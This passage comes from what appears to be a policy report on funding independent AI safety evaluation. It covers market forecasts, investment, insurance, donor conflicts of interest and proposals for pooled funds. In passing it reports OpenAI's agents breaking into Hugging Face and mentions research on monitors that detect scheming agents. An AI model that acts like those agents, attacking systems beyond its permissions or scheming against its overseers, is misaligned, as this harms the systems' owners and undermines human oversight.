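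Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the 2035 figure to £18.8 billion, nearly three times as much, from the same starting value of £1.01 billion. Reaching it would require average growth of about 30% a year. The roadmap says this could happen if Britain removes barriers to the widespread adoption of AI, but it shows no calculation. In the UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance*, the minister said more cautiously that the market could be worth "as much as" £18.8 billion. Because the larger figure depends on a policy succeeding, it is a poor basis for an evaluator's hiring plans.

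No newer official estimate seems to have replaced it. In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* still put the market at just over £1 billion in 2024 and nearly £19 billion by 2035 "if the right conditions are created".

The roadmap also mentions 161 UK-based assurance firms, far fewer than the 524. Foreign companies with British operations could account for much of the difference. According to the roadmap, third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, although independent auditing depends on them.

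The government's own spending on these firms is modest. DSIT announced a fund of £11 million, about 1% of the market's estimated value, for new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. It also planned a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a list of the skills assurance workers need. techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, now chairs that consortium.

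The government decided not to certify auditors' methods for now because those methods are still changing. It also noted that similar certification for cybersecurity products took six months to a year on average. Frontier evaluators would probably change their tests in that time.

### Why other forecasts disagree

Gartner, an American research and advisory firm, publishes spending estimates for several markets with similar names. Its *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts that spending on AI governance platforms will reach $492 million in 2026 and pass $1 billion by 2030, as regulation spreads to 75% of the world's economies. In August, Gartner (2026) forecast that the market for "securing AI" would grow by 68.7% to almost $4.8 billion in 2027, which implies about $2.8 billion in 2026. In May, Gartner (2026) had put spending on "AI cybersecurity"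 at $51.3 billion for 2026.

These three figures for 2026 all come from one firm, yet the largest is more than 100 times the smallest. "AI cybersecurity" presumably includes products that use AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and such products have little to do with checking whether an AI system is safe. Even so, someone looking for the size of "the AI safety market" could choose any of the three.

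All three are small compared with total spending on AI, which Gartner expects to reach about $2.6 trillion in 2026. Governance platforms would receive about 19 cents of every $1,000 spent. Their worldwide market would also be much smaller than the £1.01 billion (about $1.34 billion) estimated for AI assurance in Britain in 2024. The British study counts consulting, training and testing as well as software, which probably explains most of the gap.

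Two research firms agree more closely on the size of the market for "AI trust, risk and security management", another label that covers part of the same business. Grand View Research's *AI Trust, Risk And Security Management Market Size, Share & Trends Analysis* forecasts $7.44 billion by 2030, and Global Industry Analysts' *Artificial Intelligence Trust, Risk and Security Management* forecasts $7.7 billion. Their agreement is weaker evidence because it is unclear whether they used separate data.

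The research firm Dell'Oro Group reaches a similar total from a very different starting point. It expects the market for securing AI systems to grow from "virtually zero" to nearly $8 billion, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security by 2030*. Gartner's figures imply that a market with almost the same name was already worth $2.8 billion in 2026. The two firms must either count different products or disagree widely about current sales.

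The highest forecast is that the global market for "AI assurance technologies" will reach $276 billion by 2030. Karner and colleagues cite Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) for this estimate. *Assuring growth*, the 2024 paper, uses the term for products that help with alignment, security, auditing and authentication, among other things. This category is so broad that it could include a developer's own alignment research or a tool that detects fake images, and an audit firm could not compete for most of the money.

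| Forecast | What it counts | Base | Forecast value | Method | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | Assurance products and services from 524 firms in Britain | £1.01 billion of value added, 2024 | £6.53 billion, 2035 | Continues the growth of the previous five years | Promotes the British industry |
| DSIT, 2025 | The same market | £1.01 billion of value added, 2024 | £18.8 billion, 2035 | Assumes that barriers to AI adoption fall; shows no calculation | Promotes the British industry |
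| Gartner | Governance platforms worldwide | $492 million of spending, 2026 | Over $1 billion, 2030 | Links demand to the spread of regulation | Sells research and advice to technology buyers and sellers |
| Grand View Research | AI trust, risk and security management worldwide | About $2.8 billion, 2025, implied by its growth rate | $7.44 billion, 2030 | Growth of 21.6% a year | Sells the full report for $4,950 or more |
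| Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways | A very broad group of assurance technologies worldwide | Report published in 2024 | $276 billion, 2030 | Economic modelling | Think-tank report that urges Britain to enter the market early |

A ministry that wants support for an industry and a firm that sells reports about it can both benefit from a large forecast, and neither loses much if it turns out in 2035 to have been too high. These interests do not show that any of the forecasts is wrong.

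The British estimate depends heavily on which firms are counted. Counting only specialist firms would put the market at £360 million, 64% below the study's figure of £1.01 billion. At the same growth rate of 18.5% a year, this smaller market would reach about £2.3 billion by 2035, £4.2 billion less than the study's forecast. The narrower definition is closer to the market for independent assurance because it leaves out developers that supply assurance themselves.

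### Money invested in evaluation firms

Investors have put large sums into some firms that test AI. On 13 August 2026, Vals AI completed a $40 million funding round at a $400 million valuation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised on the deal. Gray Swan also raised $40 million, which it plans to spend on its commercial operations, its relationships with frontier developers and its work for other businesses.

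LMArena, which helps developers compare the quality of their models' output, has raised much more. SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) reports that LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026. Its valuation tripled in the seven months between the two rounds.

LMArena received $250 million of the $330 million raised in these four rounds. Its main product ranks models by the quality of their output, so most of the money went to a firm whose work has little direct connection with catastrophic risk. LMArena's $250 million is also more than three times the $71 million that donors promised METR in 2026. Investors, unlike donors, expect to profit, and many more customers want to know which model writes the best code than whether a model would sabotage its developer.

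A company's valuation in a funding round reflects what investors hope it will earn, so it does not measure current revenue. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports the company's statement that its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but growth alone does not show how large the business is. If Vals had $1 million in revenue in 2025, eightfold growth would bring it to $8 million, and the valuation would be 50 times revenue. If it had $5 million, the valuation would be only 10 times revenue.

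Revenue figures also leave out Vals's costs. Sacra lists three large ones: paying experts to create tests, running many models on them, and having people review the results. These costs make Vals less like an ordinary software business, which can serve another customer very cheaply. They may also protect it from rivals, who would have to pay for the same work before they could compete.

A funding round can still pay for a lot of testing. At AVERI's planned budget of about $460,000 per employee per year, $40 million would support 40 people for just over two years. After that, the company would need enough revenue to cover its costs, or more investment. If most of that revenue comes from ordinary businesses, the company will have good reason to build the tests they want.

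Some investors also sell assurance. DNV, which sells certification and other assurance services, has committed $2.5 million to the second fund of Juniper Ventures, a firm that invests only in AI assurance. This gives DNV an early look at methods it might later sell or need to compete with. AI developers may also want to own evaluators. A bid like the one OpenAI reportedly considered for Goodfire could earn investors a good return even if the evaluator had made little from audits.

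### How insurance can lead a company to buy an audit

Insurance gives companies another reason to pay for assurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the insurer that donates to AVERI, can use audits against its own standards to decide whether to offer cover and how much to charge.

Suppose a software firm sells an AI agent that handles refunds. A large retailer might hesitate to use it, because one error could repeat across thousands of orders before anyone noticed. The software firm hires an auditor to test the agent against an insurer's standard. If the agent passes, the insurer agrees to pay for certain losses, and the retailer can rely on both the audit and the promise of compensation. If the audit costs $50,000 and lowers the yearly premium from $200,000 to $120,000, the savings cover its cost in less than eight months.

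The insurer has a better reason than the software firm to want an accurate audit, because the insurer will have to pay if the auditor misses a serious fault. It can also compare claims with earlier audit reports and change the standard when certain faults keep causing losses. Over several years, these comparisons could show which tests predict real accidents.

But the insurer also wants to sell policies. A demanding standard could drive customers to a rival, and a lenient one may look harmless for years if accidents are rare. The insurer has even less incentive to be strict if it passes most of the risk to other insurers while keeping part of the premium. An insurer that writes its own standard should therefore publish it, along with enough claims information for others to judge whether it works.

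### Why insurance may not reach catastrophes

Insurance works best for losses that happen often enough to measure and are small enough for the insurer to pay. Losses from an AI agent that issues wrong refunds or leaks customer records fit this description fairly well. But insurers have no useful record from which to price events such as a model helping someone start an epidemic, and they can refuse to cover them or limit how much they will pay.

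A policy limit greatly reduces what prevention is worth to the insurer. Suppose a developer has a policy that pays up to $50 million, and each year there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that causes $1 billion of damage. The insurer's expected payout is $500,000 a year, while the total expected damage is $10 million. An audit that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected damage a year but save the insurer only $250,000, less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for even a limited audit. If the policy excluded catastrophes, the audit would save the insurer nothing.

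Many insured businesses may also depend on the same frontier model. If an insurer covered 1,000 such businesses for $5 million each, one serious flaw in the model could lead to $5 billion of claims at once. If each business paid $100,000 a year, the insurer would need 50 years of premiums to pay those claims. It would have good reason to exclude failures of the underlying model from its policies, although these are the failures a frontier audit could help prevent.

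Shared dependence on one model could also make a frontier audit more attractive to an insurer that kept covering these failures. A $1 million audit would cost $1,000 for each of the 1,000 policies, and its findings would be relevant to all of them. Insurers could each pay less by splitting the price. They would still need the developer to give their auditor access, and a developer with plenty of customers could refuse.

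Threatening to withdraw a developer's own insurance might not change its behavior. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in 2026, so it could pay for most ordinary accidents itself, and losing a $50 million policy would matter little. Smaller companies that build products on its models need insurance much more, but they cannot give an auditor access to Anthropic's training data or internal systems. Insurance will therefore probably pay for many tests of how businesses use AI, while tests for biological weapons risks or loss of control will still depend mainly on money from developers, donors and governments.

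## Whether spending follows the AI market, incidents, politics or law

Spending on safety evaluation may rise and fall with the AI market, since developers, donors and governments may all find it easier to pay for while AI companies are doing well. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for auditing AI could shrink just as the need for audits grows.

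If funding for evaluation follows the AI hype cycle, it should rise within a year or two after a large rise in AI investment and company valuations, and drop after a large fall. Flat budgets during a boom or growth during a slump would be evidence against this.

Causes other than the AI market could better explain the changes in spending. An accident, or a new model with a dangerous ability that earlier ones lacked, can frighten ministers and company directors into paying for tests. A government may want evaluators for its own purposes, such as examining Chinese models. A law may make companies buy audits regardless of their share price. If incidents mattered most, funding decisions would cluster in the months after them. If law mattered most, spending would rise when a legal duty started and stay up when the market fell.

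### The main decisions from 2023 to 2026

Capital spending in this table means the combined spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft on buildings and equipment, much of it now for AI. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that they plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. The totals for 2023 and 2024 are less precise.

| Period | AI market | Incidents and new abilities | Politics and law | Money for evaluation |
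|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Capital spending of about $150 billion | OpenAI releases GPT-4 in March | Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes | £100 million for Britain's taskforce; OpenAI pledges 20% of its computing to safety research |
| 2024 | About $245 billion | Models improve at long chains of reasoning | The EU's AI Act enters into force | $10 million for the American institute; about $17 million for METR |
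| 2025 | About $410 billion | OpenAI's o3 beats most virology experts on a written test | Both governments rename their institutes; the EU publishes its Code of Practice | £66 million for AISI, then a plan for £60 million a year; $10 million again for CAISI; $36.6 million for Redwood Research |
| January to June 2026 | About $725 billion planned for the year | Anthropic finds faults in its training environments | The president asks for more money for CAISI; two members of Congress draft a federal audit law | A third $10 million for CAISI; $7.5 million for AVERI; METR starts raising $71 million |
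| July to September 2026 | AI shares near their peak | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | California passes two laws on AI auditors; developers sign the White House accord | METR announces its $71 million; Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| October to early December 2026 | Nvidia's shares fall by almost half; Anthropic sells shares to the public | AI models find critical flaws in PHP | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | £120 million more for AISI; $22.7 million for Epoch AI; OpenAI signs four embedded assessments; no increase for CAISI |

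### What moved the money during the boom

The four companies planned nearly five times as much capital spending in 2026 as in 2023. Over those years CAISI's budget stayed at about $10 million. Britain spent most heavily at the start, before most of that rise, and then planned a cut. The first prediction therefore fails for public money, at least until October 2026.

Governments can be slow, so the president's 2026 request for CAISI may have been a late response to the AI boom. But if the claim that spending follows the AI market allows a delay of three years, it becomes very hard to test, because nearly any budget increase will have followed some rise in AI investment.

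Donations fit the claim better. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 and $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. The charity that controls OpenAI also gave more as the company grew, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Its gifts rose from $2.6 million in 2023 to $7.5 million in 2024, and the largest was $1 million for a fund that supports AI safety research. These gifts are tiny beside OpenAI's own spending, so they are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its strength.

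Redwood Research's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, in the middle of the AI boom, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay on the field's donors. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and covered it from savings. Its tax filing does not show whether donors lost interest or had given several years' money at once. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood $36.6 million. The timing of one grant can change a small organisation's income this much, so a single year is poor evidence of what motivates donors.

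Incidents explain the decisions of late 2026 better than the market does. Britain announced its £120 million about three months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two companies promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes those promises to "mounting public and political pressure". The companies could also afford them, so the AI boom may have made the response larger. But the boom had already lasted three years, so it cannot explain why both companies made the promise on the same day.

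METR announced the $71 million in commitments on 14 August, a month after the break-in, but had raised them over the previous six months. Its announcement has no monthly breakdown. If donors had committed the same amount each month, about $59 million would have come before the break-in. The real figure could be much lower if several large donors reacted quickly to the incident, though some of the money must have been committed earlier for METR to describe six months of fundraising.

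Several other decisions came before July. Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security and related work in April. By May, the president had asked for CAISI's increase, and in June Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft of a federal audit law. Incidents may have made these plans more urgent but did not prompt them.

The effect of new AI abilities on spending is harder to separate from that of the market, because a much better model raises both its developer's value and fear of what it can do. Britain created its taskforce soon after GPT-4 appeared, when the boom in capital spending had barely begun, which suggests that the model itself mattered. Better models also increase what evaluators need to spend, but CAISI's flat budget is evidence that funding does not always rise with need.

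Politics had a large effect on whether concern led to funding. Britain and the United States learned of the same break-in at the same time, but only Britain had added money by December. Their different ways of setting budgets explain this better than the size of the AI boom or the seriousness of the incident.

Legal duties have led to little spending so far, mainly because most have not taken effect. The EU's code already gives companies a reason to hire outside evaluators, but Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. A law's effect on spending would be clearest in a slump, when companies might otherwise stop buying audits.

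### What donors did in 2022

Dedicated evaluation of frontier models has existed only since about 2022 and has never been through a long AI slump, so evidence for the second prediction has to come partly from neighbouring fields. The best-known case is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later imprisoned for fraud, had been a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible per dollar and whose causes include AI safety.

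*Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that FTX's collapse removed about $32 million a year from AI safety funding. FTX's charitable Future Fund had only begun making grants that year, so the field lost expected growth more than established income. Recipients also risked losing money they already held, because FTX's creditors could try to recover it. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

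If AI shares fell, an evaluator could lose future donations but would keep those it had already received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, a director at SecureBio, argues that nobody would claw back gifts from Anthropic's employees even if the whole industry collapsed, because they earned their shares legitimately.

Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, also became poorer in 2022. Most of its money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company, lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. Open Philanthropy gave $350 million to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends, which was more than the year before but less than the $500 million it had tentatively planned. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy paused most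 new commitments in AI safety and related fields while it considered how much less money the whole field would have, and it raised its standard for new grants.

Money for AI safety was tighter at the start of 2023, just as ChatGPT was setting off the AI boom. If funding followed the AI hype cycle, it should have been easier to get. Donors' assets, mainly Meta shares and cryptocurrency, explain the timing better. AI share prices affect evaluators' funding to the extent that their funders own AI shares, and in 2022 few funders owned much AI stock.

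### Technology companies' cuts in 2022 and 2023

Technology companies also cut staff who worked on the responsible use of AI. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. Twitter dismissed most of its ethical AI team in November, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts, although it kept a central responsible AI office.

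These cuts show that a company under pressure to save money may cut people whose work doesn't directly bring in revenue. They are weaker evidence of what companies would do in an AI slump. Microsoft cut its team while spending more on AI, having just announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and a change of owner probably explains Twitter's decision better than the market does. Most of these teams also dealt with matters such as bias and product design. A frontier developer has more reason to keep staff who test for dangerous abilities, because it has made public commitments about those tests and sometimes cannot release a model without them.

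### Audit fees after the dot-com crash

In financial auditing, a new law took effect after a market crash. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. During the decline, investors discovered that large companies, including Enron and WorldCom, had published false accounts. Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a regulator for auditors and restricted the consulting work they could sell to the companies they audited.

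The Act also required listed companies to buy more auditing. From late 2004, larger companies had to assess the internal controls meant to keep their accounts accurate, and their auditors had to give an opinion on those controls. Auditors charged for the extra work, and many companies' audit fees rose by more than half within a few years. Companies had to pay for this work even if their shares had fallen.

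This is good evidence that spending on audits can grow after a crash if the law requires it. The fall in share prices alone would probably not have had this effect. Investors were also angry about losing money to fraud, and Congress could build on an audit duty that had existed since the 1930s. The timing also matches the crash less closely than it first appears, because shares were already recovering when the largest new duty began.

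An AI slump might not produce a similar law. If AI shares fell because models had turned out less useful than investors hoped, people who had warned about powerful AI could look alarmist, and politicians might lose interest. Pressure for compulsory audits would be much greater if shares fell because an AI agent had caused a disaster. Existing laws offer some protection in either case. Illinois, for example, bases its audit duty on a developer's revenue and computing, so a fall in the developer's share price would not end it.

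### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

The first real test of whether evaluation spending follows the AI market began in October 2026, when share prices fell. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the Nasdaq by 17.9% between 6 October and 20 November. He links the fall to declining confidence, tighter credit and a scandal at Nvidia. Nvidia was still reporting strong demand for its chips, so investors were worried more that AI spending would fall than that it already had.

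Evaluation money did not fall during those six weeks. Britain announced its £120 million, OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and Coefficient Giving's $22.7 million grant to Epoch AI is also dated October. So the claim's second prediction has no support so far. But six weeks is a short test, because organisations usually decide on grants and budgets months before they announce them. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's revenue had collapsed, either.

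Part of the fall had also reversed. Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, and they reached $115.10 on the first day. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November, but *Anthropic Aktie*, a report on a German investors' website, gives a closing price of $110.76 on 1 December. A fall that lasts a few weeks gives nobody much reason to change a yearly budget. The budgets that donors and developers set for 2027 and 2028 would be better evidence, especially if shares fell again and stayed down.

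### How share prices reach an evaluator

A rise in AI share prices can increase an evaluator's income if it makes a donor richer, the donor decides to give away more, and some of the extra money goes to the evaluator. Each step can fail or take a long time. A donor may hold the money for years, or give it to malaria charities instead.

Anthropic's seven cofounders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the offer price of $83, the pledged shares would be worth $112 billion. Their value reached about $155 billion at the first day's highest price, then fell by $35 billion in just over a day of trading, to $120 billion at the close on 20 November. That fall was about 500 times what METR raised in six months. On 1 December the shares were worth $149 billion.

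Anthropic and its staff may add more. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, a stake worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL gives. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company also matches employees' gifts of shares by up to three to one, and notes that the value of all this giving depends on the share price. There is no reliable estimate of how much the 5,300 employees will give. Many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, so the price then will matter more than the price on the first day of trading.

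Some of the wealth is already cash. Each cofounder was due to sell about $280 million of shares in the offering, nearly $2 billion together, and a later fall in the share price cannot reduce that. The founders cannot make larger sales until Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027.

Probably only a small part of these fortunes will go to AI safety, of which evaluation is only one part. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and its employees together had about $370 billion for charity. Giving away 10% a year would amount to $37 billion annually. TNW notes that this annual figure would approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors also gave a larger share, but would fall just as easily under worse assumptions.

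*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a forecasting model, estimates how much of donors' giving will go to AI safety. In its main case, Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation offer $6.84 billion a year for work strictly on AI safety. If the founders owned one percentage point more of Anthropic, the yearly amount would rise by about $326 million, roughly 1.5 times all such funding in 2025 (implying a 2025 total of about $217 million). The $6.84 billion figure deserves little confidence because it depends on guesses about how much donors will give to each cause.

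In the model's main case, the field cannot find enough talent to spend the full amount until 2033. If that is even roughly right, a moderate fall in AI share prices might have little effect on evaluators for several years, because donors would still have more money than the field could use. Half of $6.84 billion would be about 16 times the 2025 total.

Foundations can keep their grants steady when their assets fall. A foundation with $10 billion that gives away 5% a year spends $500 million. If its assets halved, it could spend the same amount by giving away 10%, though it could not do this forever. Open Philanthropy's cuts in 2022 show that donors do not always choose to keep their grants steady.

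### How much Anthropic stock Good Ventures' donors hold

Moskovitz and Tuna, who fund Coefficient Giving mainly through their foundation Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises Forbes' reporting that the couple moved their stake into an unnamed non-profit in early 2025. Forbes estimated in November 2025 that the stake was worth $500 million, and later said that it could be as much as 0.8% of Anthropic.

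These estimates differ widely. At Anthropic's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, a $500 million stake would have been about 0.13% of the company. A full 0.8% stake would have been worth more than $7 billion at the May 2026 valuation and about $12 billion at November's $1.5 trillion valuation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and does not name Anthropic. The stake could therefore be a small part of the couple's charitable money or most of it, and no public document appears to show which.

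Until recently, Anthropic shares cannot have paid for much of Coefficient Giving's work. According to TNW, the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014 came overwhelmingly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its budget may start to follow Anthropic's share price as the couple's non-profit sells its Anthropic stake and as Anthropic employees become donors. Coefficient Giving already invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to its funds, including one for AI safety.

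METR's rule against gifts from employees of frontier companies limits this channel but may not close it. An employee could give to a pooled fund whose managers later independently chose to fund METR, and the rule as METR states it does not clearly exclude such a grant. METR could remove the doubt by asking pooled funds where their money comes from.

### The independence objection

Donors who own shares in a company have a reason to want gentle reports about it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, discusses what happens when an AI company's employees become the main source of money for the organisations meant to oversee it. Evaluators could adapt to such donors' wishes without being told to.

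Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has said the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for potential outside reviewers. Transformer quotes a critic who predicted such donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since a donor might also refuse because it thought PauseAI's campaign would fail.

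Moskovitz answers that the shares are "entirely in our foundation" and bring him and his wife no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not go to his organization, which he told Semafor was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He also defended donors' role, arguing that governments move more slowly and that AI companies should not regulate themselves.

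These replies address the charge that the couple profit personally, but they do not fully answer the concern about the couple's grants. A foundation that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so a report that delayed an Anthropic model could reduce the foundation's budget for every cause, including global health. Generous people might find that harder to ignore than a personal loss.

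The record of one rating organisation suggests that a funder's conflict of interest doesn't always decide the result. SaferAI scores AI companies on their safety practices, and its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Anthropic consistently ranks first, but according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Outsiders cannot tell from this whether SaferAI would have scored Anthropic even lower with a different funder.

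Evaluators may also own shares. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI do, and recommend that the lead auditor hold none directly in the company under audit. Other team members would only have to disclose theirs. Banning the whole team from owning shares would be simpler, but it could exclude former employees of AI companies, who know best where to look for problems. No comparable rule applies to donors.

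### Whether donors should sell their AI shares

Donors could weaken both the conflict of interest and the link to the market by selling AI shares and buying other investments. *Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, criticizes donors for often keeping the money they plan to give in a single company's stock. *When to diversify* adds that the problem is worse when many donors to the same cause own the same shares, because a fall in the price makes them all poorer at once and no one is left to replace the lost grants.

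There is a serious argument for keeping the shares, which investors call mission hedging. If AI develops faster than expected, AI companies will probably gain value just as the world needs more safety work, so a donor with AI shares would have more to give when it was most useful. If AI disappoints, the donor will lose money, but the danger will also be less urgent.

The argument works only if shares and danger rise together. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* suggests that they might not, because if AI goes badly, AI companies could be ruined just when donations become urgent. After a serious accident, governments might shut down models and customers might leave, while evaluators received more requests for help than ever. The essay also mentions the reply that shares are more likely to fall because AI proves less powerful than expected. Both kinds of fall are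 plausible, so a donor who wants evaluators to stay funded after an accident should keep at least a few years of planned grants outside AI shares.

### How long an evaluator could last in a slump

A hypothetical evaluator spends $20 million a year. It gets $10 million from donors who hold AI shares, $6 million in fees from AI companies and $4 million from a government. AI shares then crash, donors halve their giving, company fees fall by 30% and the government pays the same. The evaluator's income drops to $13.2 million, made up of $5 million from donors, $4.2 million in fees and $4 million from the government. If its spending stays the same, it is $6.8 million short each year, and a reserve of $10 million lasts about 18 months.

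Small changes in its funding would greatly change that period. Every case in this table starts with $20 million of income and a $10 million reserve.

| Case | Income after the crash | Yearly shortfall | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | $13.2 million | $6.8 million | About 18 months |
| Donors sold half their AI shares earlier and so cut grants by only 25% | $15.7 million | $4.3 million | About 28 months |
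| A law keeps company fees at $6 million | $15 million | $5 million | 24 months |
| The evaluator refuses company fees and gets $16 million from the same donors | $12 million | $8 million | 15 months |

An evaluator that refuses company money can depend more on AI share prices than one that accepts it, if its donors' wealth comes from the same companies. Refusing fees is still reasonable because it removes the developer's direct power over the evaluator's pay, but the evaluator then needs donors with other kinds of wealth or a larger reserve.

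The evaluator could also cut its costs by 20% at once. Its annual shortfall would then be only $2.8 million, and the reserve would last about three and a half years. Most of the savings would probably have to come from staff, whose skills are hard to replace. If it instead waited a year, hoping for a recovery, it would have $3.2 million left, enough for less than six months at the old rate of spending.

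A government could fill the gap if it acted in time. An evaluator with an 18-month reserve could wait for a decision as quick as Britain's in 2026, but might run out of money waiting for Congress.

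## Pooled funds, compulsory fees and the case for guaranteed money

An evaluator would be less vulnerable to a slump if its income did not depend on one client's next contract or on its donors' share prices. Steadier income could come from a pool that several companies pay into, or from fees that a government requires a whole industry to pay. Frontier AI has one small voluntary pool, and Anthropic has said that pooled or government money should fund embedded evaluation in the long term. Accounting and medicine have relied on compulsory fees for decades.

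### The AI Safety Fund

The industry's own pooled fund dates from October 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, it has received more than $10 million from the forum's founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from four donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn). That total is about equal to three hours of Anthropic's revenue in early 2026. The forum does not say how much each contributor gave.

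The fund made its first grants in April 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 more, worth over $5 million and chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. SecureBio received money to test whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI. These 11 grants averaged around $455,000, about what AVERI budgets per employee per year.

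A pool like this can pay for work that benefits every developer but that none would fund alone. It can also put some distance between a company and the researchers it supports. But the contributors have not promised to add more money, and the forum now plans to spend what it calls the fund's "remaining" money on narrow research projects. The fund also gives grantees no right to see a developer's internal models. It supports research and test development but has not paid anyone to audit a company.

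The fund's administration has also become less independent. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first and awarded the grants, but it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum has managed the fund directly since then. The developers' industry body now handles money for researchers who may criticise its members. This matters less for a grant to study protein detection than it would for an audit of OpenAI.

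### A plan for a common assessment fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger pool that would pay for the assessments themselves, modelled on German boiler inspection. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the inspection organisations known as TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to do the same before a disaster happens.

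Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund, and charitable donors could add to it. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together and provide the initial money, but an independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide who qualifies as an assessor, select and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period so that none grew too close to one company. Assessors would also have a protected way to report interference.

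Koivula and Tlaie expected 0.05% of capital spending to come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, because the leading companies were spending from $19 billion to $100 billion. They note that big American companies pay broadly similar amounts for their financial audits. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and 0.05% of that is $363 million, a large sum for this field and five times what donors promised METR. The real amount would be lower, because some of the spending is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

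Under the proposed formula, the fund would grow and shrink with the industry. Based on the same four companies' spending in 2025, it would have raised $205 million. A 77% rise in one year would probably be more than assessors could use well, because they cannot hire that fast. If capital spending then fell by half, the fund's income would drop to $181 million, and assessors who had hired for the boom would have to lay people off. Capital spending is also an awkward measure for companies that rent their computing, because they may record most of what they spend on chips as an operating cost.

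The plan relies on companies joining and staying. A developer that received a harsh assessment could stop paying the next year, and one that never joined would still benefit from the better tests and public trust its rivals had paid for. Koivula and Tlaie accept that money alone is not enough. They want standards, accreditation, insurance discounts and clear liability laws to give companies more reason to take part, but only a law could make them contribute.

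### The fee behind American audit oversight

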